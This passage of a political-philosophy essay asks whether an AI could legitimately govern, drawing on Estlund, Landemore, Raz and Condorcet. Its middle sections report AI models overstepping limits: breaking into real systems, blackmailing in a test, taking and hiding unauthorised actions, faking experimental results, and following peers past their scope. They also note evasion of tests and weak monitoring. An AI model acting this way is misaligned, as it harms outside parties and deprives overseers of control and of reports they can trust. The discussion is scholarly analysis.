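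Political decisions are rarely well specified. Vaccine purchases come fairly close, because a health service can count infections and deaths, though it can't observe what another vaccine would have done. A carbon tax takes decades to have its full effect. Meanwhile, governments change and fuel prices move, and nobody can observe what a different rate would have done. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that people may disagree about whether real work was done well, and they certainly would about a tax. The ten-year record in the hypothetical case is therefore strongest as evidence about the vaccines, weaker about the tax and weakest about foreign policy.

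### Ambiguous questions

The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity thinks better models will not close this gap. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence takeover of democracy* (2023), he argues that the obstacle is what AI can do, a question that comes before what it should be allowed to do. Machines excel when somebody has defined the problem and collected data about it. Politics in the strict sense deals with situations that are still ambiguous, where he thinks humans have the advantage.

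A carbon tax illustrates his point. Economists may see it as the cheapest way to cut emissions, and campaigners as a penalty that polluters deserve. The treasury sees it as revenue, and people who drive long distances to work see it as a charge for living in the countryside. Each description calls for different data and a different measure of success. A calculation can find the best tax under any one of them, but someone has to choose the description first.

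Human beings face the same ambiguity. Members of parliament have no special method for resolving it, and they often resolve it badly by reusing their party's previous description. To show that people should decide, Innerarity must show that they handle ambiguity better than an AI could. He also describes AI as a device that needs tidy inputs, which fits current language models poorly because much of the text they process is vague and contradictory. The result on philosophical arguments gives him some support for now, but a lower test score doesn't show that the task is impossible for AI, as he claims, because the next model may score higher.

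His argument is stronger if some of the ambiguity does not come from ignorance. Suppose a region has to decide whether to give up a valley for a wind farm. There may be no fact about what its inhabitants want until they have argued about it, because they form their views by arguing. A parliament or a local referendum then settles the question without discovering an existing answer. Where this is true, premise 2 fails, because nobody can know better than others what does not yet exist. It fails for human experts too, though. The inhabitants don't have better judgment in that case, but the valley is theirs, which is a reason to let them decide even if an AI would have chosen equally well.

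This cannot cover all of politics. Some answers about the valley would be bad whatever the inhabitants said, for example if the turbines would collapse, and an AI might be the first to know.

### Whether a large group could still know better

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, accepts that some political judgments are better than others but denies that a superior few are the best at making them. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she argues that a large, varied group that talks and then votes will usually do at least as well as a small group of the cleverest people. One of her examples is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a single juror doubts the defendant's guilt and others then supply what he could not have known alone. A man who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade, and an old man has noticed the marks glasses left on a witness's nose.

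Part of her case rests on a mathematical result by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their model, people take turns searching for the best solution to a hard problem. Each person improves on the current solution until getting stuck, then passes it on. Experts with the same training tend to get stuck in the same places, so a second expert adds little. A varied group stops only where every member is stuck, so under certain conditions it beats a group of the best individuals.

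The argument depends on everyone being able to recognise an improvement when someone else proposes it, and on the problem being too hard for any one member of the group to solve every time. An AI that hardly ever gets stuck threatens the second condition, because people would have little to add. If they can't recognise its improvements, the first condition fails, and they may throw good solutions away. Rost also notes that Landemore has in mind people who share a cognitive architecture, and that her argument does not address an agent whose abilities differ from theirs in kind. Such a difference could strengthen or weaken the case for AI rule. An AI that makes different mistakes from people would be valuable in a mixed group, which is a reason to consult both rather than let either decide alone.

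Landemore's case for voting, as distinct from talking, draws on a 1785 result by the Marquis de Condorcet about votes between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose each voter has a 55% chance of choosing the correct option, and no voter's mistake makes another's more likely. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of 0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 57.5%. That is only slightly better than one voter, but the advantage grows with the number of voters. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time.

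These figures seem to strongly favor democracy. An AI that was right 95% of the time would be right more often than the majority of 101 voters but less often than the majority of 1,001, even though each voter is barely more accurate than a coin toss. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the theorem implies that the majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and a larger electorate does even worse.

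This result depends on voters making their mistakes independently. Suppose that on one question in ten a popular but false story misleads the public, so that each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, and that on the other nine each has about a 56.7% chance, which keeps the average at 55%. A majority of 1,001 voters will get nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it will be right about 90% of the time instead of 99.9%. Adding another million voters would not help, because the same story would mislead them too. The AI that was right 95% of the time would therefore do better than the electorate.

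Real voters share newspapers, teachers and prejudices, which can lead them to the same errors. Landemore argues that variety among voters makes their errors less alike, since people who look at different aspects of a problem tend to err in different directions. Debate can help by spreading good information, but it can also spread false stories. The theorem doesn't show which effect is larger in a given country.

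Shared errors are an even bigger problem for many copies of one AI model. Three independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority about 97% of the time. If three copies of a model are each right 90% of the time but fail on the same questions, their majority is right only 90% of the time, and the same would be true of a million copies. Asking a model the same question repeatedly can catch random slips, but not errors it learned in training. A government might use ten thousand copies of one system across its ministries and courts and get no more variety of judgment than from a single adviser. Using models from different companies would add variety, but less if the companies trained them on much the same text.

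### Knowing what is right and doing it

Most AI researchers assume that an AI could know a great deal about justice without acting justly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this view its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If so, a system could understand the public good perfectly and use that understanding only to predict what the public will say. Socrates argues in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody does wrong knowingly. If he was right, and if this held for machines, an AI that knew enough about justice would act justly, and we would not need to test its virtue separately.

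Alignment is the closest thing to virtue that researchers study in AI, though the two are not quite the same. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu asks whose objectives a model should be aligned with, since the leaders of AI companies and workers have different interests. A perfectly aligned system serves the public only if the people who set its aims meant it to. But a system that ignores its limits is unfit to be a guardian, whoever set them. Failures of alignment are therefore evidence against virtue, even where successes are weak evidence for it.

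Such failures have happened outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believes its target is simulated is much less culpable than one that knows it is real. Even so, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which discusses three of these cases and a separate one from British government testing, attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, faults also found in government departments defending their targets.

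The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This is encouraging, but the model probably had no comparable opportunity in most of them. In the second stage of the search, the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first were read by Claude, a model of the same make, which may have missed cases if the models share a blind spot.

### How well alignment training works

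Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether misalignment in the company's models could lead to catastrophe. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated this risk as low, up from very low in February. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

METR's review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared in October. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards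 or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the public version leaves out made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

If today's models are safe chiefly because they couldn't do much harm, that reassurance does not extend to a system more capable than any human institution. Defenders of hard synthocracy propose to put such a system in charge.

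Training can make models behave better. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of training older Claude models. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though advising on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits.

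Nobody can train an AI on every situation a government will face, so a governing AI would need training that carries over to new ones. Even a perfect test score should be interpreted carefully. In one version of an earlier test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that several later models never did so. It adds that Anthropic cautioned that these models might have known about the test beforehand.

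The company also said this progress did not guarantee safety in other situations. Newer tests still find misconduct. Exame describes a simulated research task in which Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised actions in 19 of 20 runs and hid 11 of them. In one run it altered files to make an experiment appear to work. The researchers chose their scenarios to find failures, and they warn that 20 runs per model cannot support a general ranking of safety.

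### When AI agents learn from one another

An AI government would consist of many agents working together, and one agent's misconduct may encourage another's. In The Korea Times, Acemoglu quotes the reasoning that OpenAI agents reportedly gave for some unauthorised activity. They noted that what they were about to do was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents correctly identified the limit before they crossed it, which is a small piece of evidence against Socrates' claim that no one knowingly does wrong, at least for current AI. One quotation cannot show how often agents reason like this.

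Such reasoning would also matter for the jury theorem. Ten thousand agents checking one another's work are a safeguard only if they fail independently. If agents treat their colleagues' misconduct as permission, they will tend to fail together, and an auditor drawn from the same population may join in. Human officials corrupt each other too, which is why governments set up courts and audit offices that recruit and promote their staff separately. A state run by AI could copy that design by using unrelated models or by having humans do some of the checking.

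These findings concern the models of 2026 and do not limit what an AI could become, since researchers change their training methods every few months. A later system might weigh risks more wisely than any parliament and keep to its limits in situations no one had foreseen. To show this, its defenders would need evidence from a system as capable as the one they wanted to appoint, because good behaviour in weaker models may come from their weakness. They would also need to know how the system behaved when nobody could overrule it.

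## Whether knowing best gives a right to rule

Suppose the system picks better vaccines and sets better carbon taxes than any minister or parliament could, and always acts on what it knows, but not everyone believes this. Premise 2 is then true. Someone defending premise 3, that whoever knows best and acts on it should have authority over the others, still has to explain why hospitals and firms would have a duty to obey.

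In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls inferring authority directly from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor knows much better than her patient what treatment he should have, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent. If he refuses, she may not sedate him and operate anyway, even if he is making a mistake. Governments can't appeal to consent in the same way, because most people never agreed to the government they live under, so people have long been tempted to justify political authority by expertise instead.

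A defender of expert rule needs a premise that links knowledge to authority, for example that whoever knows best may make and enforce laws. Estlund tested this premise on religion in a Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. If the premise were true, we could decide whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholicism was true, and Catholics could settle the question by themselves if they were powerful enough. Estlund thinks this can't be right, and that replacing Catholics with economists doesn't improve the argument. Nor does replacing them with an AI, since the same premise would allow a company's staff who correctly believed that their model knew best to put it in charge of everyone else without asking.

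### Who must be able to accept the ruler

Estlund proposes instead that nobody has authority over other people, or may coerce them, without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. He takes the idea largely from John Rawls. It is a form of public reason, the requirement that political power have a justification that all reasonable citizens could understand and accept.

This asks for less than consent, because people only have to be able to accept the justification, given their other beliefs. It also doesn't give everyone a veto. Estlund gives no weight to a man's objection that an arrangement does not make him king, or that it stops his race from ruling others. But a mistaken objection can still count. If the pope really does know God's will, an atheist who doubts this is wrong, but her doubt is neither crazy nor vicious, so a state may not use Catholic doctrine to justify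 coercing her. Some critics think only true objections should matter, since philosophers ought to care about the truth. Estlund answers that this includes the truth about justification, which may be that some false views count.

Estlund thinks claims to superior political wisdom fail this test because reasonable people disagree about who is wise. He calls such claims "invidious comparisons" among citizens. In his earlier essay on epistocracy, he admits that he assumes this point and offers no argument for it.

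An AI is not a citizen, though, so AI rule would not require telling a cement worker that the economist next door is wiser than he is. This gives some support to Donahue's view that the popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI rule. But the acceptability requirement applies to anything that claims authority over people, so it matters whether a reasonable citizen could doubt that the AI knows best.

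### Why Estlund thinks democracy passes

Parliaments also make people obey decisions they think are wrong. Estlund explains their authority by comparing them with juries. If a jury convicts a man after a proper trial, his jailer may not release him because she privately thinks he is innocent. If the jury acquits him, his neighbours may not punish him themselves. These duties hold even when the verdict is mistaken, but they would not hold if the jury had tossed a coin. A jury's authority therefore depends on its being fairly good at finding the truth in general, but not on its being right in a particular case.

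*Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2009) gives the same account of democracy. Laws bind people because they come from a procedure that all qualified points of view can recognise as tending to do better than chance. Citizens think about problems together, and nobody has to accept that some group of them is wiser than the rest. Estlund does not deny that experts might do better, because democracy only has to be the most accurate of the procedures that pass this test. So a cement company would have to pay a carbon tax that parliament had set too high, but not one set by a more accurate AI if the AI's only claim to authority was wisdom that reasonable people doubted.

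Estlund's argument ends in what he calls a conjecture. He supposes that no undemocratic arrangement would serve justice better than democracy in a way that all qualified points of view could accept. An AI with a long public record is an obvious candidate for a counterexample.

### The demographic objection

The hardest case for Estlund is Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, because the benefits of education are hard to deny. He grants that a better educated population would govern itself more wisely, but denies that the educated part of a population must therefore govern the whole more wisely, since educated people may share other traits that cancel the benefit. Graduates are more likely than others to be rich, for instance, and may misjudge poverty without any ill will. Literacy tests in the American South kept many poor Black citizens from voting, which excluded the people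 who knew most about one of the region's worst injustices.

A follower of Mill could correct for this by giving the extra votes to a group of graduates with the same mix of races, classes and sexes as the country. Estlund replies that a critic may still suspect the graduates of biases that nobody can measure, such as a higher rate of racism, or even of one that nobody has thought of. As an example of the latter, he imagines that educated people are more sexually frustrated than others and govern with an irrational puritanism. The critic doesn't have to prove that such a bias exists. Given how privileged groups have ruled in the past, her suspicion is not crazy or vicious, and Estlund thinks that is enough to defeat the proposal.

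Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, restate the objection as selection bias, a standard problem in statistics. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may be at higher risk than people who don't, because doctors mostly prescribe them to people who were already at high risk. Political knowledge could work the same way.

In a hypothetical country, 500 voters are partisans and 500 care little about politics. Knowing the candidates' policies makes anyone ten percentage points more likely to vote for the better candidate. Without that knowledge, partisans choose correctly 40% of the time, because they interpret everything in their own party's favour, and the others do so 60% of the time. Partisans enjoy following politics, so 450 of them pass a test of political knowledge, while only 50 of the others pass. Those who pass choose correctly (450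 × 50% + 50 × 70%) ÷ 500 = 52% of the time, and those who fail do so 58% of the time. Knowledge helps everyone who has it, but letting only those who pass vote would lower the average voter's accuracy from 55% to 52%.

Ingham and Wiens claim that nobody can tell whether real countries are like this, because there is no direct measure of who votes correctly, and reasonable people disagree about which option was best. They also say that their argument gives no positive reason for universal suffrage.

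### Whether an AI escapes the objection

An AI has no race or social class, but the objection only requires that something which makes a ruler more capable also distorts its judgment. Ingham and Wiens write about voters, but their reasoning easily extends to AI. Training the most capable models is expensive, and the investors who fund it have interests that may influence what a model learns to value. Models also get much of their knowledge from text by people who write a lot, and those people are not a fair sample of the people who pay carbon tax. Selection could add another bias. A government would presumably appoint the model with the best test results, but a model that can tell when it is being tested may score higher because of that and then behave worse in office.

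Someone also has to choose the AI's values. If a few hundred employees of a company choose them, the cement worker again has to accept that other citizens' judgment should count for more than his own. Letting the public set the goals, as Sætra proposes, would remove much of this difficulty.

In some ways it would be easier to clear an AI of suspicion than a class of graduates. Researchers can give an AI the same case a thousand times, changing only whether the affected town is rich or poor, and retrain it if its answers differ, which they can't do with a parliament. But this only deals with biases somebody has thought to look for. Anyone who suspects that an AI has hidden faults currently has better grounds than Estlund's critic of the graduates, because evaluators have repeatedly found models misbehaving in ways their developers did not intend.

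Aristotle thought that a group usually judges better than its wisest member. As Estlund notes, he made an exception for a person so much wiser than everyone else that consulting the others would gain nothing and lose much, and he said that such a person ought to rule. A defender of AI rule might appeal to this exception, since a superior AI might meet the description even though no human plausibly has. But Estlund's test would require the AI's superiority to be beyond reasonable doubt as well as real.

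### Whether majorities have a better claim

Caplan objected that majorities boss people about just as experts would. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses*, Estlund agreed, and accepted that some bosses are legitimate. He denied only that "because I know best" could make anyone a legitimate boss, whether it came from economists, the pope or his own mother. Caplan replied there that "because I know best", when true, is a much better reason than "because there are more of us".

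Estlund gives a third answer, which is that a democratic procedure is fairly reliable and that everyone reasonable can see this. Without that answer, Caplan would have a good case. Caplan's other complaint is harder to meet. He suspects that the acceptability test is circular, because someone has to say which views are reasonable. If every popular view counts as reasonable, democracy wins by definition. Under any other standard, many popular views may be unreasonable, and Caplan considers the average American's economic views "at least moderately crazy and vicious". Estlund could avoid the circularity with an independent account of reasonableness, but he mostly leaves open which views qualify. This would matter a great deal under AI rule, because an AI that could decide which of its critics were reasonable would always pass the test.

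Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, argues that democracy fails Estlund's test as well. He holds that an objection to one form of government is unsound if it would rule out every plausible form, and he then constructs a demographic objection to democracy. Large groups may have the advantage of numbers, but voters may also share biases that cancel it. He cites Caplan's finding that the public underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, and studies suggesting that racism lost Barack Obama many votes in 2008. People may dispute how much these biases matter, but it is at least reasonable to think they outweigh the wisdom of the crowd, and that is enough for the objection to succeed under Estlund's test.

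Estlund argues that unequal voting needs an extra justification because, unlike majority rule, it formally and permanently subjects some people to certain others. If no such justification is available, equal voting is the default. Mulligan replies that if power without a justification is illegitimate, the default should be no government at all. He is right that democracy needs a justification too. But the difference Estlund points to is real, because a voter who loses this year may win next year, while no citizen could ever take the AI's place. This objection is about people's standing, so better decisions would not answer it.

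Mulligan also complains that no evidence could ever satisfy someone who objects to a flaw that nobody can name. He sees three ways out: conclude that no government is legitimate, give up public reason, or adopt a stricter definition of "reasonable". He prefers the last, which would require an objector to have at least some evidence. That seems right. Today's critics of AI rule could meet this standard by pointing to recorded failures of alignment. If later systems stopped producing such failures, the objection would weaken, whereas under Estlund's looser standard it might last for ever.

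Lippert-Rasmussen makes a similar criticism in *Estlund on Epistocracy*. An objector has to accept some system of government, so she can't reject one for a possible hidden flaw when her preferred alternative may have one too. He adds that hidden traits can be helpful, since educated people might be less prejudiced than others. He also points out that Estlund's test sometimes permits rule by the wise. In a country where nearly everyone was a Nazi, the majority's objections would not count, and the test would not rule out a claim by a few decent people to authority over the rest.

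He also considers milder forms of epistocracy, in which different groups have more say on different subjects. An AI with authority only over vaccines would be one example, and citizens would have to accept much less about its wisdom than if it governed everything. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* suggests another way around the objection. It argues that reasonable people can reject giving experts extra power, but not procedures that reduce the power of the ignorant. Parliament could apply this idea by letting the AI rule out tax rates that would certainly miss the emissions target, and then choosing among the rest itself.

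Lippert-Rasmussen still rejects premise 3, but for a reason that would apply even if everyone agreed on who the experts were. What a government can achieve depends partly on who decides, because people may cooperate less with decisions they had no part in. Suppose the AI would buy a vaccine that protects 90% of those who take it, and parliament would buy one that protects 80%. If 80% of people would take a vaccine chosen by parliament, but only 60% would take one chosen by the AI, then parliament's choice protects 64% of the population and the AI's protects 54%. If the AI chose parliament's vaccine instead, people would still distrust the choice, and only 48% would be protected. So the AI should not decide in this case, even though it knows best. The result would be different in a country that trusted the AI more than its politicians.

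### Whose objection would count

Estlund's test would probably exclude some of the proposal's opponents. A man who thinks vaccines contain tracking devices has a crazy objection. A cement company that opposes the AI only because it wants other people to pay for its pollution is much like the man who wants to be king.

A doctor might reasonably object that the system will misjudge side effects in patients unlike those in its data, but a long record could answer that objection. Independent statisticians could publish the system's forecasts beside the results for thirty years, with separate figures for small groups of patients. If the forecasts proved accurate, denying the system's skill at forecasting might be as unreasonable as denying that literacy helps voters. Rost doubts that citizens could assess the performance of a system whose abilities far exceeded theirs, but they could at least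 count infections and deaths. The record would have to include years in which ministers could not refuse the system's choices.

The carbon tax is a harder case. A man who drives long distances to work may suspect that the system has learned to undervalue life in the countryside. Another critic may object to how it weighs the interests of people not yet born. If the system discounts future harm by 1% a year, £1,000 of damage in fifty years counts as about £608 today. At 5% a year, it counts as about £87. A tax equal to the present value of the damage would therefore be about seven times as high at 1% as at 5%. Choosing a discount rate is partly a moral decision, and successful forecasts give little evidence about which rate is right. The system's results cannot show that it chose correctly either, because people would need to agree on how much the future matters before they could judge the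 results.

A public record could therefore remove most reasonable doubts about the system's forecasts, but not about the values that guide its decisions. Choosing between a safe vaccine purchase and a gamble also depends on values, though usually less than setting a carbon tax does. Parliament could narrow the disagreement by setting the discount rate itself and leaving the calculation to the AI. Citizens would then be asked to accept the AI's arithmetic and Parliament's moral judgment.

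### Authority on other grounds

Mulligan and Lippert-Rasmussen seriously weaken Estlund's test, particularly the idea that an unnamed and undetectable flaw is enough to defeat a proposal, but they do not show that knowing best is sufficient for authority. Viehoff also rejects the step from expertise to authority, without relying on a special acceptability requirement. By contrast, *Political Authority and Expertise* argues that expertise can be a ground of legitimate authority, but that sufficiently robust expertise is often unavailable on complex political issues. A superior AI might supply that expertise, so this limit could disappear as AI improved.

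Even if everyone agreed that the AI knew best, that alone would not give it a right to rule. Estlund doesn't base democratic authority on accuracy alone either, but also on what he calls normative consent. Suppose a man who has often helped his neighbour now badly needs the neighbour to help clear out his garage and follow his directions. The neighbour would be wrong to refuse. Estlund argues that a wrongful refusal would not free the neighbour from the duty to follow the man's directions, though it would not entitle the man to use force. He thinks it would likewise be wrong to refuse the authority of a decent jury system, because everyone has a duty to help prevent the humanitarian disaster of a world without public justice.

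An AI could in principle gain authority in this way. If an epidemic were killing thousands of people a day, and no reasonable person could deny that only the AI could organise the response, refusing its authority over vaccines might be as wrong as refusing a jury's authority. Its authority would come from people's duty to prevent those deaths, and its skill would be a condition of that duty. The argument would be much weaker if parliament could save as many lives by following the AI's advice, because people could then do their duty without giving the AI authority.

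People could also authorise an AI directly, for example by electing it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation, such as elections, within a community of relative equals. It warns that deferring to a superintelligent AI would make the authorisation unconditional, because nobody would feel qualified to resist a judgment they considered superintelligent. Voters might then keep a legal right to dismiss the AI but never feel competent to use it.

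## When obeying an AI would help people act on their own reasons

Knowledge might also give a ruler authority by helping people act on reasons they already have. A hospital manager, for example, has good reasons to buy the vaccine that will protect her patients best. If she is more likely to choose it by following an AI's orders than by using her own judgment, she may have a duty to follow them, whatever other people think of the AI.

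Joseph Raz built his theory of authority on this idea. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He calls his answer the service conception, because he thinks an authority's right to direct people comes from the service it does them. Nobody has to elect the authority or like it, and nothing in the theory obviously requires it to be human. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that Raz gives consent and respect only a small role. They may make a government legitimate if it otherwise just falls short, but not if it serves people badly. Of the main modern theories of authority, Raz's is the most open to government by AI.

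### The conditions of authority

Under Raz's dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. An AI that orders vaccines for the hospital should consider how well each one works, what it costs and which patients are most at risk, because the manager ought to consider those things herself. The AI should not favour a manufacturer its developer has invested in. The manager's reasons need not be selfish, and she need not be aware of them. If a vaccine works, she has a reason to buy it even if she believes it is useless.

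The directive then replaces her own weighing of those reasons. Raz compares this to a court case, in which the judge's verdict replaces the arguments on both sides. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The board has already weighed the fun against the risks, so a member who thinks it got the balance slightly wrong should not weigh them again and act on the result. She may still think about the ban and complain about it. The ban gives her what Raz calls an "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It excludes only the reasons the board was supposed to consider, so if a child is drowning and an inflatable ring is the only thing within reach, she can throw it in.

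A directive is normally binding when people would act on their reasons better by treating it as binding than by relying on their own judgment. This is the normal justification thesis, the central claim of the theory. The authority only has to do better than the people who obey it would do on their own, so it can be imperfect and will sometimes bind them to its mistakes.

Raz's independence condition limits authority to matters on which deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. An AI might choose better spouses for people than they choose for themselves, but that would not give it authority over whom they marry. Raz thinks people partly create their own lives through their commitments and relationships, which they could not do if someone else made these choices for them.

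People must also be able to know that the authority is legitimate. If the manager cannot tell a good AI from a bad one, she may happen to obey a good one, but obedience is not a reliable way for her to act on her reasons. How much she should investigate depends on the stakes.

### How sure the manager needs to be

Suppose the manager regularly has to choose between two vaccines. On her own she picks the better one 60% of the time. A good AI would pick it 90% of the time, but a bad AI, which looks the same to her, would pick it only 40% of the time. If *p* is the probability that her AI is good, then by obeying it she will choose correctly with probability

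0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p*.

This is greater than 0.6 only if *p* is greater than 0.4. She can therefore gain by obeying even if the AI is slightly more likely to be bad than good, because a good one would improve her choices by 30 percentage points and a bad one would worsen them by only 20.

So far, the worst thing a bad AI can do is pick the wrong vaccine. An AI with aims of its own might also use its position to leak patients' records or make itself difficult to replace. Suppose that each decision left to a bad AI carries an expected harm worth two correct decisions. Obeying a bad AI is then worth 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 per decision, and obedience pays only if

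0.9*p* − 1.6(1 − *p*) > 0.6,

which means that *p* must be greater than 0.88. The good AI is no worse than before, but the manager now needs to be more than twice as sure that she has it. A defender of AI rule who talks only about how well the best systems decide has left out the number that matters most here.

### Vaccines, medicines and religious education

The answer also depends on how often the person obeying would choose correctly on their own. Without the extra harm, someone who is right 80% of the time needs to be more than 80% sure that the AI is good to expect better results from obeying it. Someone who is right 92% of the time would do worse by obeying even a good AI.

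*Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley 2023) describes authority on Raz's theory as "piecemeal". Raz's example is a pharmacologist, who may know more about a drug's safety than the officials who regulate it. An AI's rules about which medicines are safe might bind most people in a town but not the pharmacologist, although its rules about bridges could still bind her. Her expertise would matter less where the point of a rule is that everyone follows the same one, since she has as much reason as anyone else to drive on the agreed side of the road.

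Authority can also vary by subject. The case for obeying an AI is strongest for something like vaccine purchases, where people often miss the better answer and few of them mind who finds it. The case is weaker for religious education. Even if an AI knew which upbringing would be best for a child, parents who simply carried out its instructions would not be passing on their own faith or doubts. The independence condition protects their choice. It gives less protection to a citizen's opinion about the carbon tax, because no citizen sets a tax alone in a democracy either.

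Governments claim far more than this patchwork of authority, because they claim to bind everyone in their territory on whatever they decide to regulate. Raz concluded that even reasonably just states claim more authority than they have. An AI government that made the same claim would face the same objection. Its orders would bind some people on some subjects, but its superior ability would not automatically give it authority over other people or other subjects.

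### Why not just take its advice seriously?

Himma (2007) argues in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right* that people can usually get the benefit of someone's superior judgment without obeying. Many patients with serious illnesses read the latest research and discuss it with their doctors. They would be foolish to ignore a doctor's recommendation, but they can give it great weight and still make the decision themselves. If that works as well as obeying, they have no reason to let the doctor decide.

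Himma allows exceptions to his argument, since it might be sensible to obey an adviser known to be infallible and sincere, or one whose ability so far exceeds one's own that second-guessing would be dangerous. He thinks such a large gap is not normal between competent adults and human authorities. It could become normal with a superior AI, so his argument works less well against AI than against doctors. But people would still need to know that the AI was sincere, since a large gap in ability also makes deception easier.

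Raz had his own objection to giving an authority's opinion extra weight. A person who still disagrees after adding the weight is relying on her own judgment, which is worse than the authority's. Suppose the manager's AI is certainly good and its mistakes are independent of hers. In 100 choices between two vaccines, they will disagree about 42 times, with the AI right in 36 of these cases and the manager right in 6. If she followed her own judgment in a random half of the disagreements, she would choose correctly about 75 times, compared with 90 if she always obeyed.

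Quigley answers that disagreements differ, because people sometimes have information that the authority lacks. Suppose that in 5 of the 42 disagreements the manager knows something relevant, such as that the hospital's freezer has failed and one of the vaccines would spoil. If she is right in 4 of those 5 cases, overriding the AI in them alone would raise her total from 90 to 93. She needs to recognise these cases, but she doesn't need to know more about vaccines than the AI. Quigley suggests that people should disobey only when they are quite confident, perhaps more than 75% sure, with the exact level depending on the stakes and how well they know their own limits.

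His examples involve people with no special expertise. In one, a government sensibly restricts travel between districts during a pandemic. A woman's sick relative lives a few streets away, just across a boundary, and is not getting proper care. She knows nothing about epidemiology, but she knows that the boundary had to go somewhere and that its exact position has little to do with her relative. In a real example from early 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised most people against wearing masks while asking them to leave masks for medical workers. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical training, pointed out in the New York Times that this made little sense, and the agency changed its advice the following month.

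Raz allowed people to disobey when an authority makes a clear mistake, one they can see without repeating its reasoning. Quigley replies that many serious mistakes are not obvious but can be found by thinking. If commanders order a pilot to bomb a city late in a war and tell him that this will save lives overall, he can't see at a glance whether they are right. He should think hard and be ready to act on his conclusion. But if he may do that, the order has not replaced his judgment. He also can't work out beforehand which orders need this scrutiny, because he doesn't know when he will learn something that makes an order suspicious.

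Quigley therefore recommends a habit of obedience in place of Raz's exclusionary reasons. People would follow a reliable government's laws without much thought, but stop and think when something looked wrong. This would save them nearly as much effort as exclusionary reasons would, and they could still use their judgment when it was needed.

Part of this argument depends on laws being crude. An AI could ask every household about its circumstances and give each one a different instruction, so the woman with the sick relative might receive permission to travel. This would remove many of the exceptions, though not those that arise because the AI has missed something or contradicted itself. It would also make the habit harder to interrupt, because people who had followed good personal instructions for twenty years might no longer notice bad ones.

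If Quigley is right, the AI's good results give the manager a reason to comply most of the time, but she does nothing wrong when she overrides it on good evidence. Under hard synthocracy, the AI's decision would bind her even then.

### Who may demand obedience

The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks Raz's theory leaves out the most important part of authority, the standing to demand obedience. McBride (2011) describes Darwall's counterexample in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. Darwall has good reasons to save for his retirement, and he might save more successfully by treating a financial expert's instructions as binding. The normal justification thesis would then seem to give her authority over him. But she has no right to his obedience. If he ignores her, he is being unwise, but she can't complain that he has wronged her.

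Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority, but denied that the case meets his condition. Once she has told Darwall which fund to choose, he knows what to do as well as she does and can act on that knowledge without obeying anyone. According to McBride, Raz thought instructions do more than convey knowledge when they coordinate people or settle an otherwise vague boundary.

This reply saves the theory but greatly weakens the case for AI authority. When the AI announces which vaccine is better, and the manager has good reason to believe it, she knows which one to buy. The AI has helped her as an expert helps a client. With the carbon tax, its announcement would also create a duty. Even if every rate between £80 and £100 a tonne were acceptable, firms would need a single figure, and they would have a duty to pay £87 rather than £85 because someone had chosen £87. But a parliament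 could choose a figure in that range just as well as an AI could. The AI's superior knowledge matters mainly for finding the range, which it can do as an adviser, and much less for choosing a figure within it, which requires authority.

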